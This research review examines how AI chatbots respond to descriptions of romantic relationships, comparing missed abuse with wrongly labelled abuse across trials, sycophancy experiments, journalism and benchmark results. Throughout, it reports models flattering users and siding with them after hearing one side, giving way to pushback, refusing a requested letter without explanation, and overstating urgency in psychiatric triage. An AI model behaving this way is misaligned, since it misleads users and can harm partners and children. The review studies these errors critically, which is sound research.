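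Rees and colleagues are more optimistic than Feltner and colleagues. They cite a review in which 76% of 17 studies in primary care found some benefit. That review counted a study as a success if at least one outcome improved, which is an easy standard to meet when a study measures many. They also describe a trial in which violence fell both among women who received a referral card and among women who received a longer session with a nurse. They suggest that disclosing the abuse may itself have helped. The trial had no group that received neither, so it is hard to know whether violence would have fallen anyway.

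### Automated advice

Several trials have tested help delivered on a screen. In Norway, *Safe Pregnancy intervention for intimate partner violence* tested a seven-minute tablet video about abuse and ways to stay safe. All 317 pregnant women in the trial had reported experiencing abuse at some time in their lives. The video didn't reduce violence, but only 39 of the 251 women in the final analysis had experienced any in the year before the trial, so there was little recent violence to reduce.

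Online safety decision aids are closer to what a chatbot does. I-DECIDE in Australia, isafe in New Zealand, iCAN in Canada and myPlan in the United States ask a woman about her relationship and what matters most to her, such as her children or her privacy, and suggest steps that fit her answers. Trials have generally compared them with websites that give every visitor the same information. I-DECIDE did no better than the standard site on women's confidence or depression, and women in both groups of the iCAN trial improved by similar amounts. The isafe trial found less violence among Māori women who used the aid but no clear benefit overall. An American forerunner of myPlan didn't reduce violence overall, but after a year more of the women who used it had left their partners.

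These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that tailored advice would stop the violence. But they don't show that online information is useless, because the comparison sites also gave women safety information. The trials mainly tested whether tailoring that information made it more effective.

### Applying the trials to a chatbot user

One explanation for the screening results is that recognising abuse achieves little by itself. A woman who learns that her partner is abusive still has the same partner, rent to pay and children to look after. If this explanation is right, just telling her "this is abuse" has a small *B*, as the earlier example assumed.

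Another explanation is that the trials offered weak help, mostly a few minutes' conversation or a list of phone numbers, to women who hadn't asked for it and had often come to the doctor about something else. The successful programmes around pregnancy support this view, but the Australian trial counts against it, since even several sessions with a trained doctor didn't reduce violence. Both explanations are probably partly right. Recognition with little follow-up has no large effect on violence. Longer support sometimes helps, and the best evidence for this comes from pregnant women and new mothers.

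A woman who tells a chatbot about her boyfriend has at least noticed that something is bothering her. She is more like the women who signed up for an online decision aid than women in a waiting room, and she may be more ready to act on what she learns. This is less true of a woman who mentions that her boyfriend tracks her location while asking a chatbot to write him an apology letter, because she hasn't asked for help with the relationship.

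The screening trials also didn't test the mistake a chatbot is most likely to make, which is telling someone that an abusive relationship is fine. Nobody reassured the women in the control groups this way, so the small differences in the trials could understate the harm of missing abuse.

Follow-up is harder to judge. A chatbot can easily spend more time with a user than the two hours or so that DOVE added, and it is available at any hour. But a home visitor can see the flat, get to know the woman over months and put her in touch with people nearby. It is unclear whether conversations with software can replace any of that, and a single reply is much more like the Illinois video than like DOVE.

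A reduction in violence is also a demanding measure of success, because it depends on what the partner does. If Carla learns that other people would find her boyfriend's behaviour frightening too, she may ring a friend she hasn't spoken to for months. She may also find out how to leave safely before she tells him she is going. Either could matter a great deal to her, but a trial that counted only violent incidents could miss the benefit.

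## What a wrong label costs

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Anna that her boyfriend is emotionally abusive after she describes the row over the birthday dinner and the two days of sulking. The harm this does is *H* in the threshold formula. The 3 units used in the earlier examples for a plain statement of abuse were an assumption, and no study seems to provide a real figure. There is some evidence on who is harmed, but it is uneven.

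| Who bears the cost | What could go wrong | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user | She stops trying to make up with a decent partner, or leaves him | Experiments measure the effects of flattering advice, but not of a wrong abuse label |
| Her partner | He can't answer the accusation, and may lose his relationship and home | People report that it happened to them |
| Children | Their parents fight more, or separate | People report a few cases, but nobody has measured the harm |
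| Victims of real abuse | Warnings become so common that people ignore them | Only an argument so far |

### Asking about abuse and declaring it

The two screening trials that looked for harm covered 935 women in total and found none. In Ontario, 591 women answered questions within 14 days about how the screening had affected them, such as whether it had made life at home more or less difficult. In New Zealand, participants, clinicians and research staff reported no adverse events, but Feltner and colleagues note that it isn't clear how the researchers monitored for such events.

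This is fairly good evidence that a question about abuse does little harm, so it supports giving a low *H* to asking Anna whether she is afraid. It is much weaker evidence about the harm of telling her that her boyfriend is abusive. The Ontario researchers passed any worrying result to a clinician instead of giving women a verdict. Women answered the questions about harm whatever their screening result, and in the wider Ontario data the tool wrongly flagged about one woman in ten, so a harm confined to those women would be easy to miss in the overall results. Two weeks is also too short to find out whether a couple stayed together, and the trial didn't cover the women's partners.

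The Australian trial of counselling for women who were afraid of their partners measured harm over a longer period, at 6, 12 and 24 months. According to USPSTF, about the same share of women reported harm with counselling as without it. Some women said that their abusive partner knew they were in the trial, and those partners were not significantly more likely to get angry or restrict the woman's freedom if she was in the counselling group. That is reassuring about retaliation, but these women had good reason to be afraid, so the result is evidence about *B* rather than *H*.

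USPSTF also lists possible harms of screening: shame, guilt, self-blame, retaliation or abandonment by the perpetrator, and the consequences of a false positive, such as labelling and stigma. The list applies to older or vulnerable adults, men and other groups outside its recommendation, not to the women of reproductive age it wants clinicians to screen. In its reply to public comments, though, the panel says it is "deeply concerned" about the risk of harm from screening for partner violence in general. Of the listed harms, only labelling and stigma are specific to a wrong label. The panel presents the harms as possibilities rather than findings, and it found no studies of harm to men.

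### Whether users act on the advice

The label does Anna very little harm if she ignores it, but *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that many people wouldn't. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The figure was 62% for the most serious problems and above 60% when the advice had high stakes.

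But 60% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so some of the 76% may just reflect how readily people say yes to this question. Most of the problems were fairly minor, and a filter replaced any harmful reply before the participant saw it. Following advice about a relationship could also mean anything from having a talk to moving out. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which is a little worrying for Anna's case. But the researchers didn't deliberately vary how surprising the advice was, so surprise may not have been the cause.

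Other experiments suggest that people resist AI advice more. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites one in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices had incentives attached. But a chatbot that calls Anna's boyfriend abusive will probably give reasons, and they may sound good to her because she supplied the facts.

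### Taking the user's side

The experiments closest to a wrong label test a milder case, in which a chatbot takes the user's side in an argument. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where other users had agreed that the poster was in the wrong.

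Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to be either sycophantic or critical. Participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies on these seven-point ratings.

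| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source significantly changed these effects. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effects. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better advice.

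The effect was smallest in the live chats, the most realistic of the three. Whether it is harmful depends on the relationship. Anna walked out of her boyfriend's birthday dinner and may well owe him an apology, so it would be a pity if a chatbot talked her out of apologising. Carla, whose boyfriend has made her too afraid to see her friends, has nothing to apologise for, and feeling more in the right might do her good.

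These results don't give *H* directly. The formula compares giving a reply with leaving it out, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. They had no neutral condition, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. They measured what people intended to do, not what they later did. The live chats deliberately used fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). No experiment tested the effect of calling the other person abusive. Couples often resolve unfairness with an apology, but few people would want to make up with an abuser, so the label could well have a larger effect.

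*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,075 people, including a three-week study. By the end of the three weeks, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. This could make a wrong label harder to correct. If Anna asks the AI instead of a friend who has met her boyfriend, she might not hear that he always sulks and it always passes.

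Some users regret acting on a chatbot's help. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who sent messages that Claude had drafted and later felt that the words weren't their own. It quotes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". The paper also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions, so a developer who relies on those ratings may not notice the problem.

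### What a breakup costs

The most serious harm to the user is probably the loss of a relationship worth keeping. *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had ended a romance or a close friendship in the previous three years; twelve had ended a romance. Before the breakup, they had wanted an honest outside opinion and, if they decided to go ahead, some encouragement. They thought AI might provide a neutral second opinion. They were mostly imagining how they might use it, so the interviews can't show what a chatbot's advice does to a relationship. They do suggest that people would turn to one when a wrong label could tip the decision.

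Fu and colleagues also summarise earlier research on breakups, which has linked them to depression and lower self-esteem. But people in one study named an average of five positive changes after a breakup, and leaving an unhappy relationship can be a relief. So a breakup that follows a wrong label isn't always bad for the person who leaves. If Beth leaves her boyfriend because a chatbot has wrongly called him abusive, she might still be better off, because he reads her messages and won't let her read his.

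### The partner who can't answer

Most of the evidence about partners comes from journalism. Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages* (Futurism, 2025) draws on interviews with more than a dozen people who say chatbots played a key part in ending their marriages or long relationships. Several said their spouses had suddenly accused them of abuse, which they deny, after long, therapy-like conversations with ChatGPT. Others described milder accusations. One man said his partner had told him that, according to ChatGPT, he wasn't supportive. A woman said her husband had quoted ChatGPT against a couples counsellor who challenged him, and had then refused to go back.

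Anna Lembke, a professor of addiction medicine at Stanford, also told Harrison Dupré that a good therapist helps people see their blind spots and their partner's point of view, while a chatbot mostly offers validation. This is an informed opinion about how chatbots could do damage, but it doesn't show how often they do.

The interviews have serious limits as evidence of wrong labels. People who blame a chatbot for their divorce are more likely to talk to a journalist than people whom a chatbot helped to leave. Readers hear from only one spouse, and a man who had abused his wife would also deny it. Many of the couples are fighting over custody, which gives both sides a reason to present themselves well. Harrison Dupré reviewed chat logs and court records, which can confirm what a chatbot wrote but not what the marriage was like. She acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been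 bad, in which case the chatbot may have given good advice.

One husband's story comes closer to showing a mistake, because someone checked the advice. He was divorcing his wife when she made a large purchase they had agreed to avoid. He complained to ChatGPT, which called her behaviour manipulative and urged him to take legal action. The next day his lawyer told him the purchase was fine, and he realised he had done what he blamed his wife for. The lawyer was judging a legal question, not the wife's character, but one conversation with a person who knew the case was enough to calm the husband down.

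The harm to a partner can also be small. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the Financial Times that a girlfriend had used ChatGPT to explain how badly he had behaved when she broke up with him. Hinton disagreed and wasn't very upset. A man who loses his home and sees less of his children is harmed far more. In the earlier example, the boyfriend bore 2 of the 3 units of harm, but we can't use these accounts to confirm or correct that figure.

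### Children

The Futurism article includes two distressing stories about children. In one, a ten-year-old heard his parents arguing and texted them, "please don't get a divorce." According to his father, his mother asked ChatGPT to write the reply. In the other, a woman driving her family asked ChatGPT aloud to judge her wife's behaviour while their two young children sat in the back. Both couples later separated. We can't tell how much of the children's distress came from the chatbot, since parents also argue in front of their children without one.

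The larger harms are a matter of argument. A parent might use a wrong label to keep a child from the other parent, who is safe. But a chatbot that misses abuse could leave a child with a dangerous parent, so concern for children doesn't clearly favour a higher or lower threshold for calling a relationship abusive. In *AI Can Make Mother-Blaming Sound Professional*, the Safe & Together Institute, which trains professionals who work on domestic abuse cases, argues that an agreeable AI will reinforce their tendency to blame mothers and draw attention away from the abuser's behaviour as a parent.

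### Warnings that people stop believing

If chatbots call many ordinary partners abusive, people may also ignore the warnings that are correct. A woman in real danger might dismiss a warning because her friend got the same one after an argument about the washing-up, and her sister might not take it seriously either. This is plausible, but testing it would require tracking how people respond to warnings as they become more common.

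In the earlier example, which used invented values, naming a warning sign and offering a helpline did 240 units of good to the 60 women with an abusive partner and 80 units of harm to the 80 women without one. Disbelief would have to cancel two-thirds of that good before the reply did as much harm as good. The calculation leaves out the much greater loss that would follow if people also learned to distrust warnings from doctors and helplines.

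### When the controlling partner is the user

Suppose Carla's boyfriend asks the chatbot before she does. He writes that his girlfriend sees people behind his back, hides her phone and goes cold whenever he asks who she has been with. He says he feels manipulated and asks whether this is emotional abuse. If the chatbot says it is, it misses his abuse of her and wrongly calls her abusive in the same reply.

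In the table of four outcomes, this reply would count as a correct warning because the relationship is abusive and the reply flags abuse. Anyone who tests chatbots on messages like his therefore needs to record whom the reply blames, as well as whether it mentions abuse.

Psychologists call a similar pattern DARVO, short for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender". Jennifer Freyd introduced the term in the 1990s to describe how people may respond when someone confronts them about harm they have done. They deny it, attack the other person's credibility and claim to be the real victim. In experiments that Sarah Harsey and Freyd published in 2020, students who read a perpetrator's DARVO response found the victim less believable and more to blame. Teaching students about the tactic beforehand made them harder to mislead.

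*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* draws on five techniques that Gresham Sykes and David Matza described in 1957, which offenders use to excuse themselves: denying responsibility, denying the injury, denying that there is a victim, condemning the people who condemn them, and appealing to higher loyalties. Studies of partner violence regularly find abusers using the same techniques, describing their violence as provoked, trivial, deserved or a sign of commitment. These excuses can also make victims doubt their own experience and discourage them from seeking help.

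Carla's boyfriend may sincerely feel wronged when she stops showing him her phone, and every fact in his message may be true. This makes DARVO a poor test for a chatbot. A man whose girlfriend abuses him and then falsely accuses him of abuse will also deny the accusation, question her honesty and say that he is the victim. A chatbot that treated this as a sign of guilt would wrongly label people who need help.

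Reports of chatbots siding with the wrong partner have the same weakness as the Futurism interviews. In the recording from the car, ChatGPT accuses the wife in the passenger seat of "avoidance through boundaries" after she asked her spouse not to fight in front of the children. The recording is good evidence that a chatbot can treat a reasonable request as a fault, but it doesn't show whether either woman was controlling the other. In *Chapter One*, jessmaeve describes surviving a relationship in which a partner's AI "analysis" of her turned suspicion into control. Her account is first-hand but gives only her side. The podcast *Weaponising AI* goes further and describes ChatGPT as biased towards the abuser. CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* (2026) reports that the domestic violence charity Refuge has also found that chatbots can help abusers harass their victims.

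The threshold formula can go badly wrong here if *p* is only the chance that the relationship is abusive. Suppose that of 100 men who send the boyfriend's message, 35 have an abusive girlfriend, 35 are controlling their girlfriends, and 30 are in an ordinary relationship going through a bad patch. A model would be right to estimate a 70% chance of abuse, which is above the 60% threshold for a plain statement. But the chance that the girlfriend is the abusive one is only 35%.

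Suppose also that calling her abusive does 2 units of good if she is abusive, 3 units of harm if neither partner is, and 10 units of harm if she is the victim. Across the 100 messages, that adds up to 70 units of good and 440 units of harm, including 350 to women like Carla. So *p* has to be the chance that the person the user is complaining about is abusive.

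## Which errors current models make

Most tests of language models on partner abuse include only abusive relationships, so a program that answered "this is abuse" to every message would get full marks. These tests can measure how often models miss abuse. To measure how often models wrongly call a relationship abusive, researchers also need examples of ordinary relationships and a way to decide which ones are ordinary.

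### Plain descriptions of abuse

The easiest cases are those where someone has already described the abuse in full. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who had experienced partner violence and turned each person's answers into a short case description. In one, the partner of 22-year-old Louise monitors her movements, shoves her, spits at her and makes her hand over her earnings. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet recognised partner violence in all 50 descriptions, and their severity ratings matched the person's own in 88% and 86% of cases, respectively.

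With 50 cases and no misses, the true miss rate for descriptions like these could still be as high as about 7%. A bigger limitation is that the descriptions were so clear and the prompt asked the models to look for risks. Risks are harder to detect in conversation. Vowels and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Amanda, a chatbot for relationship problems, picked up only a minority of the risks that a human coder found. Both models in the newer study also date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

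Other tests do not require a model to recognise abuse. *Empathy, bias, and data responsibility* (2025) compared ChatGPT and Llama with AinoAid, a chatbot for women who have experienced gender-based violence. The instructions to ChatGPT and Llama said that the people they were supporting had experienced such violence.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* evaluated replies from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two specialised chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, to 193 questions about partners who misuse phones, accounts and other technology. It found that 81% of the replies were inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective, and that 60% left out critical safety warnings. Eight replies to people worried about spyware on their phones recommended a VPN, which doesn't deal with spyware. Some of the 114 survivors in a separate survey found the replies too long or hard to follow.

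These errors are in the help models give rather than in recognizing abuse, but they still affect the threshold for a warning. A correct warning does less good when the advice that comes with it is poor, which lowers *B* in the threshold formula.

A 2026 paper by Foriest, Ajmani and De Choudhury comes closer to testing whether models recognize abuse. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the paper examines whether chatbots' replies to English-language disclosures of partner violence offer concepts that help people make sense of what has happened to them. This could reveal when a model fails to name abuse, but not when it wrongly calls a relationship abusive, because all the messages disclose partner violence.

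### An apology letter in nine languages

Chang and colleagues tested a harder case, the scripted request for a letter in which a woman takes the blame for not sharing her location with her boyfriend. They wrote eight versions of it, varying the boyfriend's reason and how upset he was, and translated them into nine languages. In June 2026 they sent each version in each language to seven models, seven times per model, and collected 3,528 replies.

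GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to write the letter in all nine languages. The other five models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, were less consistent. The table shows how often those five refused outright and how often they described the tracking as control. The last column averages the results across the boyfriend's four reasons.

| Language | Refused the letter outright | Named the control |
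|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76% | 64% |
| English | 70% | 60% |
| Catalan | 61% | 81% |
| Russian | 55% | 85% |
| French | 52% | 73% |
| Arabic | 50% | 61% |
| Spanish | 47% | 75% |
| Hindi | 36% | 58% |
| Chinese | 20% | 62% |

Among the languages tested, English has the second-highest rate of refusals to write the letter but one of the lowest rates of replies that call the tracking controlling. A model can refuse without explaining why, or write the letter and add that the tracking is controlling. Whether the reply calls the tracking controlling is the better measure of missed abuse, because a woman who gets an unexplained refusal may not learn that anything is wrong. About four in ten of the five models' English replies did not call it controlling.

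The models from outside the English-speaking world did worst in their developers' own languages. DeepSeek refused in 84% of cases in English but only 2% in Chinese, and Alibaba's Qwen in 96% and 25%. The French model Mistral refused least often in Spanish and French. These companies may have done less safety training in their own languages than American companies did in English, but the study can't confirm that. A shortage of training text doesn't explain the pattern, since the models did better in Catalan than in Spanish.

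In some languages, the boyfriend's excuse also affected how often the models named the control. In Hindi, the five models named it in 83% of replies when the woman wrote that he wanted to keep her safe, but in 40% when she wrote that his ex had cheated on him. In English, the rates ranged from 54% to 64%, with no reliable difference between the excuses. Across all nine languages, the models named the control more often when he was very upset (73%) than when he was less upset (65%). This is reassuring, because his distress could easily have made the replies more sympathetic to him.

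The clearest examples of missed abuse are replies in which a model agreed the woman was to blame or presented the tracking as devotion. The five models did this in 49% of Hindi and Chinese replies, compared with 10% of English ones. These figures are less certain than the others because human coders didn't separately check them.

All 3,528 replies were to the same unhealthy situation, so they don't show how often models make the opposite mistake of seeing abuse where there is none. For example, a model would make that mistake if Anna asked for a letter apologising for leaving her boyfriend's birthday dinner early, and it refused and warned her about control. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may well write Anna's letter without objecting, but a model that treated every apology to a boyfriend as a sign of abuse could have scored just as well as they did.

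### Reddit posts without a reference standard

Real posts vary more than a script. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether each of 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice described intimate partner violence. The models could answer yes, no or unclear. The researchers rewrote each post into four versions, one for each combination of a male or female writer and a male or female partner. The table gives the share of posts for which each model answered yes.

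| Model | Woman writes about a man | Man writes about a woman | Man writes about a man | Woman writes about a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 36.3% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |

(The paper isn't consistent about which version of GPT it tested.)

Gemini flagged abuse about twice as often as GPT in the same posts. Prama and colleagues had no reference standard, so we don't know how many posts describe abuse or which model was more accurate. In the first column, GPT flagged 16 of every 100 posts and Gemini flagged 32. If 30 in every 100 posts describe abuse, GPT missed at least 14 of them. If only 15 do, at least 17 of Gemini's flags were wrong.

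Some of the gap may come from how the models answer uncertain cases. Only a yes counted as a flag, so a model that often answers "unclear" will seem less likely to suspect abuse than one that usually answers yes or no.

Another part may come from what each model counts as abuse. Gemini reported abuse through technology in 17% to 19% of posts, while none of the others went above 6%, even though all four answered the same questionnaire. Gemini may therefore be more likely to label it abuse when a partner reads someone's phone, as Beth's boyfriend does. This could make Gemini more accurate than the others if abuse is defined by loss of freedom, but more likely to apply the label wrongly if it is defined by fear or injury.

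The posts aren't typical of what people send to chatbots, either. Prama and colleagues kept only those with an identifiable victim and perpetrator, which would have removed many arguments in which both people behaved badly. These are the kind of arguments a model might wrongly call abusive, so the study would be a limited test of that error even if experts had classified every post.

### The same behaviour from a man and a woman

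Because only the genders change in the rewritten posts, they can show whether gender affects a model's judgment without a reference standard. All four models found abuse less often when a male writer's partner was a woman than when his partner was a man. After allowing for differences between posts, the odds of finding abuse with a female partner were about half as high for GPT and 17% to 25% lower for the other three models.

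This is not quite the comparison that matters to most users, who are in relationships between a man and a woman. There, GPT and Grok flagged about 3 or 4 fewer posts in every 100 when a man wrote about a woman than when a woman wrote about a man. For Gemini and Llama the difference was less than 1 in 100, which could easily be chance. When the writer was a woman, GPT and Grok found abuse less often if her partner was also a woman, but Llama found it more often. (Gemini's figures for the two same-sex versions are identical on all ten of the paper's questions, which looks like a copying error.)

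*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also examined gender, but with users who describe their own bad behaviour. In one scenario, a beekeeper spends the money set aside for winter sugar on something else and tells their partner to trust their vision. Other scenarios involve reading a partner's private messages, emotional blackmail or mild violence. Each has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

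All ten models in the study were harsher on men. In the relationship scenarios, they blamed the user entirely an average of 23 percentage points more often when the user was a man. GPT-5.4 did so in 90% of replies to men and 68% of replies to women. Men also got more instructions and less empathy. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the replies, which often revealed whether the user was a man, so bias in its scoring may explain some of the gap.

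These studies suggest that models often take the same behaviour less seriously when a woman does it. This makes them more likely to miss abuse when a man's girlfriend abuses him. It might also make them more likely to call a man abusive when he has done nothing seriously wrong, but Si and colleagues can't show this because they kept only scenarios that were clear violations. Whether a model should have the same threshold for men and women is a separate question.

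### Agreeing with whoever is asking

From a million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026, Anthropic picked out about 38,000 in which people wanted personal guidance. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. In the relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

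Pressure from users seems to be part of the reason. Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average for other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

The 25% is a rate of sycophancy, not of wrong labels. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position and gave praise in proportion, but it couldn't check what the partner was like. If Claude told someone that her boyfriend was "definitely gaslighting" her, the verdict was overconfident but may have been true. Sycophancy can lead to either error, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sycophantic replies wrongly blamed a partner and how many missed abuse.

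Researchers can detect one-sidedness without knowing who is right by giving a model the same story from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) did this with 1,000 conflicts from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark built partly from Reddit posts. On that benchmark, models had approved of users' behaviour in 42% of the cases where Reddit users had not. Each conflict was presented in two messages, one from a person Reddit users had judged not to be at fault and one giving the opposing party's version. The models had to say whether the writer of each message was in the wrong. A model that found neither writer in the wrong was siding with whoever was speaking.

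When Klem and Peters tested DeepSeek through the developer interface (API), it cleared both writers in 82% of pairs, compared with only 43% on the public chat page. On most of their measures, however, they found more sycophancy on the public pages. Researchers mostly test models through the API, so their results may differ from what someone gets by typing the same message into the public version.

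The method would also suit abuse, though these conflicts were not chosen for it. Researchers could pair Carla's message about her boyfriend with his message about her. If a model calls him abusive when she writes and her abusive when he writes, it has almost certainly made a mistake, which researchers could find without a questionnaire.

A model can also reach a verdict too early without taking the user's side. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash on 24 researcher-written prompts that don't contain enough information for a firm conclusion. In one, a woman laughs at everything her date says but leaves without mentioning another meeting. Only 9 of the 72 replies, collected in March 2025, left the question open. The rest settled on an interpretation or gave advice that assumed one. In 10 of the 18 replies about early romance, the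 model expanded the user's tentative interpretation into a fuller story.

The standard was strict, because a reply failed if it assumed things were merely awkward and recommended a direct conversation. One author coded the replies, and none of the prompts involved abuse. But the phone message is just as ambiguous as those prompts. A model that behaved this way would answer the message as if it could only have come from Anna, or only from Carla, and the answer would be wrong for the other.

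### Could less sycophancy mean more missed abuse?

Anthropic used its findings to train newer models. It identified ways people push for agreement, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations about relationships that included them. Claude produced two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded the replies against the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

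Anthropic tested its new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This is difficult because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and Claude Mythos Preview also improved. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from new training data, because other things also changed between versions.

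A fall in one-sided verdicts is good news only if the right ones disappear. Suppose a model tells 100 users that their partner is abusive, and 40 of the partners really are. Training that removes half of these verdicts at random prevents 30 wrong labels but also loses 20 correct warnings. Training that removes only mistaken verdicts prevents 50 wrong labels and loses no correct warnings. A classifier that counts verdicts based on one side of the story would report the same 50% improvement in both cases. (A lost verdict isn't always missed abuse, because the model may still say that it is worried and ask a question.)

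Nearly every survivor who writes to a chatbot gives a one-sided account, and a survivor who gets a lukewarm first reply may respond with much more detail. If Carla writes that her boyfriend's silences frighten her, and the model suggests that he may need some space, she might list five months of incidents. A model that had learned to hold its position would mistake this new evidence for pressure to change its answer.

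*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its scoring. A model should change its answer when a user supplies new facts, but not because the user insists or is upset. Under these rules, a model that refused to reconsider after Carla's list would fail.

The training could also reduce missed abuse, because a model that agrees less readily might not agree when a woman blames herself. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The same attention to earlier messages could help a model notice that a user has mentioned in passing that she no longer sees her friends.

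Anthropic's report on the training doesn't measure missed abuse, so it doesn't show which effect was larger. Chang and colleagues' results don't show this either, because the Claude model they tested was not one of the two in Anthropic's report. The *FIGS* results are only indirect evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in simulated conversations on everyday subjects, including intimate relationships, in which the user kept pressing for a particular answer. The models tended to give in or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. A dismissive reply could discourage someone from disclosing abuse, but it doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the abuse.

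Measuring the effect directly would take a fairly large test. If the old model missed 10% of abusive relationships and the new one missed 15%, researchers would need about 700 abusive cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer if both models answered the same messages.

### Serious and mild cases in the same test

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors in psychiatry. The researchers wrote messages based on 112 invented cases. They covered 28 kinds of problem, such as depression with a risk of suicide, and created four versions of each, ranging from one that needed only routine care to one that needed immediate assessment. The chatbots had to choose between these four levels of urgency.

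The models rarely missed an emergency, choosing a lower level in 23 of 415 trials, or 5.5%. But in the less urgent cases they recommended faster care than necessary about 61% of the time, which accounted for 763 of their 786 mistakes. They did worst on cases that called for an assessment within a week, getting only 20% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Like Beth's relationship, these cases give some reason for concern but are not crises. Clinicians also found the middle levels harder, and across all levels any two of them agreed on a case only 63% of the time.

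The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels, so those that missed the fewest emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency the most. But some of the exaggeration was unnecessary. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted each chatbot's answers by a fixed rule, accuracy improved and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. The rule also worked on newly written messages about the same cases, though it might not work as well on new cases.

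Chatbots might also recognise Carla's situation and overreact to Anna's, but the psychiatric results may not carry over, because those messages contained all the relevant facts, usually in more than 500 words, and the phone message is three sentences long. The direction of the errors also varies. Weilnhammer and colleagues mention a test on general medical cases in which ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies. GPT found partner violence in only about one in six of the Reddit posts, which suggests that it doesn't flag abuse indiscriminately.

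No published test seems to do the same for partner abuse, with abusive relationships alongside ordinary ones that look similar. A basic version wouldn't be hard to make. Researchers could write Anna's, Beth's and Carla's versions of the phone message, changing only details such as whether she can read his phone and what happens when she refuses to hand over hers. They could also add the boyfriend's account of each relationship and swap the genders. The test should include the original three sentences too, because a good model should recognise that it can't tell from them whether the relationship is abusive, and should ask for more detail.

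For now, the main studies measure the two errors like this:

| Study | What the models responded to | Missed abuse | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels and colleagues | 50 detailed descriptions of abuse | Yes, in obvious cases | No |
| Chang and colleagues | A request for a self-blaming letter | Yes, in one scenario | No |
| Prama and colleagues | 475 unclassified Reddit posts | Only differences between models and genders | Only differences between models and genders |
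| Si and colleagues | Users who admit to bad behaviour | No | No, only a gender gap in blame |
| Anthropic | Real requests for guidance | No | Only overconfident verdicts, right or wrong |
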